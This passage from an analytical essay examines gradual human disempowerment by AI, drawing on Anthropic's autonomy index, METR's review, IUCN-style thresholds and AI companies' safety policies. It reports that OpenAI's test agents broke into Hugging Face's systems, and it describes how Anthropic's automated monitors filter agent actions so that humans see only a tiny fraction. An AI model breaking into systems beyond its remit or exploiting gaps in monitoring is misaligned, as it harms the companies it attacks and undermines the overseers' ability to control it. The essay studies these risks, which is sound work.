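In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring decisions. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work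 and was fully autonomous in none.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic measured itself, with Claude doing much of the measuring. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including chat messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

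Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later company study, from October, which found that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked more total hours than Anthropic's staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. A Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that these hours measure computing and tool use, not the amount of useful work, and that beginners made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 and 9% in June 2026. This drop would fit with substitution, but the company was also growing fast and reorganizing, so AI may not be the only reason.

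In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on its outside review of Anthropic. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR had access to unpublished results and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

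METR's estimate does not confirm the 26% figure, because it concerns the speed of progress, not the share of work that Claude leads. It is also less independent than it sounds, because METR relied partly on Anthropic's own index of test results. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Globaia notes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other work.

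METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If so, part of the apparent doubling comes from the choice of baseline.

Whatever their flaws, these figures show a rapid change. Even if each reading of the index had an error of 5 points, a rise of 25 points in six months would stand out. Delegation inside AI companies is therefore a poor example of a decline too slow to notice. The calculations above matter more for changes that take decades and that no one has a commercial reason to measure, such as a change in how much of their country's law legislators understand.

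### Sudden incidents and slow trends

Noticing a trend helps only if people act on it. Jedlička complained that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He could cite the summer of 2026, when a leading company paused some of its work and others called for a slowdown, but whether those events support him depends on what people were reacting to.

Anthropic was responding to a trend in its June article, which gave figures on code and asked for a way to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI worldwide, with checks that everyone was complying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that the company did not want to pause alone, because this would only change who was in the lead. The request came before the summer's best-known incident, so it is evidence that people can respond to gradual change. However, Anthropic only asked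 for the means to pause and did not stop anything.

In at least one clear case, a sudden event led an AI company to pause work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after it discovered the break-in.

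The September calls for a slowdown are harder to classify. Ghaffary attributes a surge of public anxiety to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace. The essay was about the speed of development, which is a trend, but it followed a break-in and a much-publicized resignation. The similar request in June had come before both. The sudden events may therefore have drawn attention to an old concern. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because AI had also become more capable since June.

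President Trump had heard the warnings, but he dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. A better measurement would not necessarily have changed his mind.

The evidence from 2026 gives Jedlička partial support. People responded quickly, but the clearest case of a company stopping work followed a break-in, and the fears were mostly about machines escaping control. A population that slowly lost its bargaining power, or came to rely on chatbots for its opinions, might never produce an event like the attack on Hugging Face. If AI systems became more reliable as people handed them more decisions, incidents could even become rarer as human influence declined.

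Incidents can still help people notice slow trends, because a sudden scare may create demand for the regular measurements needed to detect a gradual decline. Anthropic published its September index amid growing public concern about AI, and Ghaffary describes it as part of an effort to let people track the technology's progress. Such measurements would need to continue after the scare had passed, and someone would still have to decide which readings called for action.

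### When the measurers change too

All of the calculations so far treat error as random, so that it cancels out over time. Error does not cancel out this way if the people or machines doing the measuring are changing along with everything else.

Suppose human influence still falls by 1 point a year, but a panel of experts estimates it, and their standard for meaningful influence loosens by 0.8 points a year. The readings then fall by only 0.2 points a year, or 4 points over 20 years. The chance that a comparison with the baseline raises the alarm after 20 years is 14% instead of 88%, and the cumulative method takes about 28 years instead of nine. If the panel's standard loosens by a full point a year, the readings never fall at all. A bigger panel would not help, because averaging reduces random errors but not a change in standards that all the experts share.

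Asking ordinary people how they feel could be even less reliable. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it kept believing it. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction might therefore see its ratings rise while the problem got worse.

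People are also unreliable judges of rapid change at work. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR put the company's progress at about twice its earlier speed. One person's output can rise without speeding up the whole company as much, but the gap is still large enough to suggest caution. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticized an earlier Anthropic assessment for relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

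AI graders are cheaper than human ones and can read far more, but they change too. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the truth for all but the severe cases. The check also applies to only one version of Claude. If a company used its newest model as the grader each year, its index could change just because the grader had changed.

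Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how small the human part of such a system can be. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The staff depend on the machines to choose those 50. The choice may be right, but nothing the staff read would reveal a pattern that the machines consistently overlooked.

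The scale also depends on human attention, because human supervision separates AL4 from AL5. According to the Russian report on Anthropic's October study, reading everything Claude produced in its sessions with staff could take more than half the working week in some teams. If supervisors simply approved everything, as an overseer in the benefits office could, the index might stay at 26% while human control over that 26% disappeared.

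One partial remedy is to keep a set of old records and mix them, unlabelled, into each new batch. If graders in 2026 called a conversation "severe" and graders in 2036 call the same conversation "mild", the graders have changed. If the grader is an AI, researchers can also keep the 2026 version and run it again. However, an old grader might misjudge kinds of work that did not exist in 2026, and a new one might recognize the old records and treat them differently.

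Even a successful test would show only that the graders' standard had changed. The later graders might have become complacent, or they might have learned that some kinds of reliance on AI are harmless, as relying on satellite navigation is for most sailors. Deciding between these explanations raises the same difficulty as deciding whether generation 0 or generation 20 should judge the end state.

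## Whether a line drawn by decision can stand in for a natural one

People whose standards drift can protect themselves by choosing a number in advance and acting when they reach it. Legislators often set such numbers when a term is vague. There may be no exact age at which a child becomes mature enough to vote, but many countries let people vote at 18. A society could similarly agree to stop delegating once machines made a certain share of its decisions, without first finding out which step is the last that still counts as human. It is less clear what such a limit would achieve.

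### What a voting age does

Parfit (1984) accepts in *Reasons and Persons* that people can settle the puzzle of the heap by decision, for example by agreeing to call ten grains a heap but not nine. The tolerance premise would then be false, because removing one grain from a heap of ten would leave no heap, and nobody need think they had missed a deeper truth.

Parfit thinks that drawing a line by decision helps much less when the question is whether a person survives. If people set Derek's limit at 50 switches, it would still be irrational for him to think that 50 is as good as ordinary survival and 51 is as bad as ordinary death, since the two outcomes barely differ. Parfit writes that the choice of limit "cannot justify any claim about what matters".

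The voting age looks like a counterexample, because a one-day difference in age can decide whether someone can vote, which matters. Pummer answers that the day makes this difference only in combination with the law. The large difference is between being under 18 where the law excludes people that young and being 18 where the law admits them. If parliament lowered the age to 17, many people would gain the vote overnight without becoming any wiser.

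Legislators can make a line important by attaching consequences to it, even if Parfit is right that the line does not reveal anything important that was already there. Suppose a treaty bans further delegation after stage 25 of the transformation series. Going on to stage 26 would then break the treaty and might lead to inspections or sanctions, so the two stages would really differ. But the treaty could not make stage 25 a safe human world and stage 26 the end of humanity. A government that treated everything before stage 25 as harmless would be making the mistake Parfit describes, and so would a citizen at stage 26 who concluded that humanity was lost.

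The exact position of a line can be arbitrary even when its rough position is not. A voting age of 3 or 60 would be plainly wrong, while 17, 18 and 19 are all defensible. Any of them will exclude some thoughtful teenagers. Testing each person's maturity instead would let examiners exclude people they disliked, as officials in the American South did with literacy tests.

### Thresholds for a vanishing species

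The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses chosen lines in its Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. Under IUCN (2012), a species normally counts as Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The threshold is 50% for Endangered and 80% for Critically Endangered. IUCN settled these values through wide consultation and admits that they have "no formal justification". It also warns that a category alone may not determine which species to help first, because costs and the chances of success matter too. This is consistent with Parfit's point, since a species that has lost 51% of its population is in much the same position as one that has lost 49%.

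The IUCN thresholds are useful partly because they have stayed the same. If they had kept changing, it would be hard to tell whether a species' new category reflected a change in its population or in the rules. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that IUCN has not changed the criteria since 2001, although it has updated the guidelines for applying them 16 times. By 2025, assessors had classified 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened.

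The same method applies by analogy to the human share of important decisions. If this share falls by 1% of its current level each year, then after *t* years people keep 0.99ᵗ of their original share.

| Period | Share lost | Category, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | Below every threshold |
| 36 years | 30.4% | Vulnerable |
| 69 years | 50.0% | Endangered |
| 80 years | 55.2% | Endangered |

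Measured over ten years, the loss would never reach the 30% threshold, because it is 9.6% in every decade. The share would have to fall by about 3.5% a year to reach it. But if parents are about 27 years old on average, three human generations last about 80 years, and the loss over that period is past the threshold for Endangered.

Human generations may not be the right unit for measuring institutions. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that IUCN scales its time windows to generation length because long-lived species can decline as quickly as short-lived ones but take much longer to recover. By the same reasoning, the window for delegation should depend on how long it takes to rebuild a lost ability. A country might replace its call-centre staff within a year but need decades to replace its senior judges.

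The shape of the decline also matters, and the *Red List Guidelines* (2025) treat exponential, linear and accelerated decline separately. If the share instead fell each year by one point of its original 100, as the decision score would in a series that moved one stage a year, people would lose 10% in ten years and 80% in 80. The 80% loss would count as Critically Endangered. After the first decade, the two declines would differ by less than half a point.

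A moving window also compares the present only with the recent past, so it can understate a long decline. If the human share fell by 1% a year for 300 years, it would end at about 5% of its original level, but the loss over the last 80 years would be 55% and the category would still be Endangered. IUCN can catch such cases with a separate criterion, which classes a species with fewer than 50 mature individuals as Critically Endangered whatever its recent trend. A rule for delegation could likewise include a fixed minimum, such as 20% of important decisions.

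Sharp thresholds also make small errors in measurement look important. If a population has fallen by between 45% and 55%, it could be either Vulnerable or Endangered. Since 2001, the guidelines have used fuzzy arithmetic, which carries a range of values through the calculation and gives a range of possible categories. The assessor then picks one based on how much risk seems tolerable.

This makes the data fuzzy but leaves the thresholds sharp. Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman proposed making the categories fuzzy as well. With invented numbers, a species might start to belong to the Endangered category at a fall of 40% and belong to it fully at 60%. A fall of 49% would make it Endangered to degree 0.45, and a fall of 51% to degree 0.55. This describes the similarity between the two cases better than a sharp threshold does. But someone still has to choose the 40% and 60%, and an agency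 deciding whether to fund a nature reserve still has to choose what degree is high enough.

### Acting while people can still undo the loss

IUCN's thresholds rise to 50%, 70% and 90% when the causes of a decline are clearly reversible, are understood, and have stopped. A fall of 55% then makes a species Vulnerable instead of Endangered. This suggests that a better reason for drawing a line at a particular place is that people should act before they lose the means of restoring their influence.

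Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar idea to define permanent human disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of how a disaster could come about and which safeguards would have to fail. On their definition, humanity is permanently disempowered when it has permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and any realistic means of restoring that influence, even if people are still numerous and rich. Temporary delegation does not count, however extensive it is.

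The definition separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. A limit on the machines' share of decisions applies only to current influence. A government might exceed that limit by letting machines run its ports for a month after an earthquake. A government that closed the schools that trained its engineers and judges would be in more danger, but it would stay within the limit if it still made most decisions itself.

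People also have a reason to treat two otherwise similar steps differently if only one of them can be reversed. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of going well, which is worth 10 units, and a 20% chance of going badly. A bad result means a loss of 5 units if people can undo it and 100 if they can't. The reversible step then has an expected value of 8 − 1 = 7 units, and the irreversible one has an expected value of 8 − 20 = −12. A sensible person would take the first and refuse the second, whatever she thought "humanity" meant.

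The phrase "realistic means" is vague, however. If 1,000 trained engineers could take back control of a country's power grid, then 999 surely could too, and so on down to none. The phrase also sets no exact limit on how long a restoration may take or how much hardship it may cause. Nor is it clear whose influence counts. If one dictator can switch off every machine, humanity has kept a means of control in one sense, but most people have not. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold, and acknowledge that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count involves moral judgments.

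This vagueness is less of a problem than vagueness about "human". In the example above, if the chance of undoing a bad result is *p*, the expected value of the step is 19*p* − 12, so the step stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below about 63%. That cutoff depends on what people stand to gain and lose, so it would stay the same however they used the word "realistic". The expected value also changes gradually around the cutoff, falling by only 0.19 units when *p* drops from 64% to 63%. Anyone using this method would still have to estimate the chance and the stakes, and for a whole society those estimates would be very rough.

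Permanence is also difficult because nobody can observe it directly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A rule that required proof of permanence could therefore take effect only when it was useless. Conservationists have a similar problem with species that nobody has seen for years. IUCN calls a species Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. Since 2008, however, its guidelines have also let assessors mark a Critically Endangered species as "Possibly Extinct". A society could likewise act on a warning that a loss might be irreversible.

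Drills could provide some of the evidence for such a warning. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation has to be reversible in practice, because an organization can keep its legal authority and its access to the machines but have no workable alternative to them. A law might require every hospital to run for two days a year without AI, and forbid further delegation at any hospital that failed. The choice of two days would be as arbitrary as a voting age, but the drill would test an ability that people have good reason to keep.

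A hospital might pass a drill by borrowing 50 doctors from its neighbours, but that would not work if every hospital lost its software at once. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that success in local recovery exercises does not show that a civilization could recover from a much larger disruption.

### Whether companies keep to their own lines

A line also needs someone to respect it when doing so is expensive. Two AI companies faced this problem in 2026.

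Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's web page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a comprehensive rewrite built on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

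In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach its "Critical" level for dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. On 3 September, two days after the announcement, OpenAI began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

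OpenAI's line therefore triggered extra controls but did not prevent the release of a "Critical" model, so whether it held depends on which of these it was meant to do. Anthropic changed what its line required, making a pause depend on having a lead. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, however dangerous their models are.

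Changing a line is not always a failure. At IUCN's congress in 1996, people questioned whether the Red List criteria worked for commercially exploited marine species. IUCN held a review involving workshops and hundreds of scientists, adopted changes in 2000, published the revised criteria in 2001 and has not changed them since. IUCN did not sell the fish it was assessing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own rules and judged their own models while having products to sell.

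Another IUCN rule might help. Assessors move a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but normally they may move it to a lower one only after it has failed to meet the higher category's criteria for at least five years. An AI company could likewise tighten its safeguards at once and loosen them only after years of good evidence. That would make it harder to relax a rule just before a profitable release. But a company that can rewrite its policy can also remove the required delay, so the delay would be much more credible if a regulator enforced it.

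### Too early or too late

Since nobody knows exactly when restoration becomes impossible, any chosen line will probably be too early or too late. A line drawn too early can also do great and irreversible harm, so irreversibility does not automatically favour caution. For example, if diagnostic software would save 1,000 lives a year, banning it for ten years would result in 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

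The main argument for drawing a line early is that people can correct it later. If they find after ten years that it was too strict, they can move it and enjoy the benefits from then on. If a line comes too late, there may be nobody left with the power to change it, and every later mistake becomes harder to fix. This argument assumes that people will be willing to relax a strict rule, but doctors whose jobs depended on a ban might defend it long after evidence showed it was too strict.

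People also need time to respond. Suppose the transformation series moves one stage a year and the last chance to restore human control comes at stage 60. If training enough engineers to do it takes 15 years, the training has to start by stage 45. If people also need nine years to confirm that the decline is real, the line has to be at stage 36 or earlier. At that stage the machines may be working well and the danger may still look hypothetical, so people would face strong pressure to move the line. A later line that people kept to could protect them better than an earlier one they abandoned, as long as it still left enough time to act.

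Some of this conflict disappears if the line protects people's ability to take over again without limiting their use of AI. A hospital could use the diagnostic software on every patient and still pay its doctors to read some scans unaided. If the software saved $100 million a year and the unaided reading cost $10 million, the hospital would keep 90% of the savings, and its patients would still get the better diagnoses. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend such measures, including retained expertise and independent infrastructure, and say they may need to be in place well before a crisis.

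Competition could make even a 10% cost hard to bear. Practice also helps only with tasks people can do, so it would not help the benefits office once only software could apply the rules. Legislators would have to keep the rules simple from the start and give up whatever more complicated rules would have achieved.
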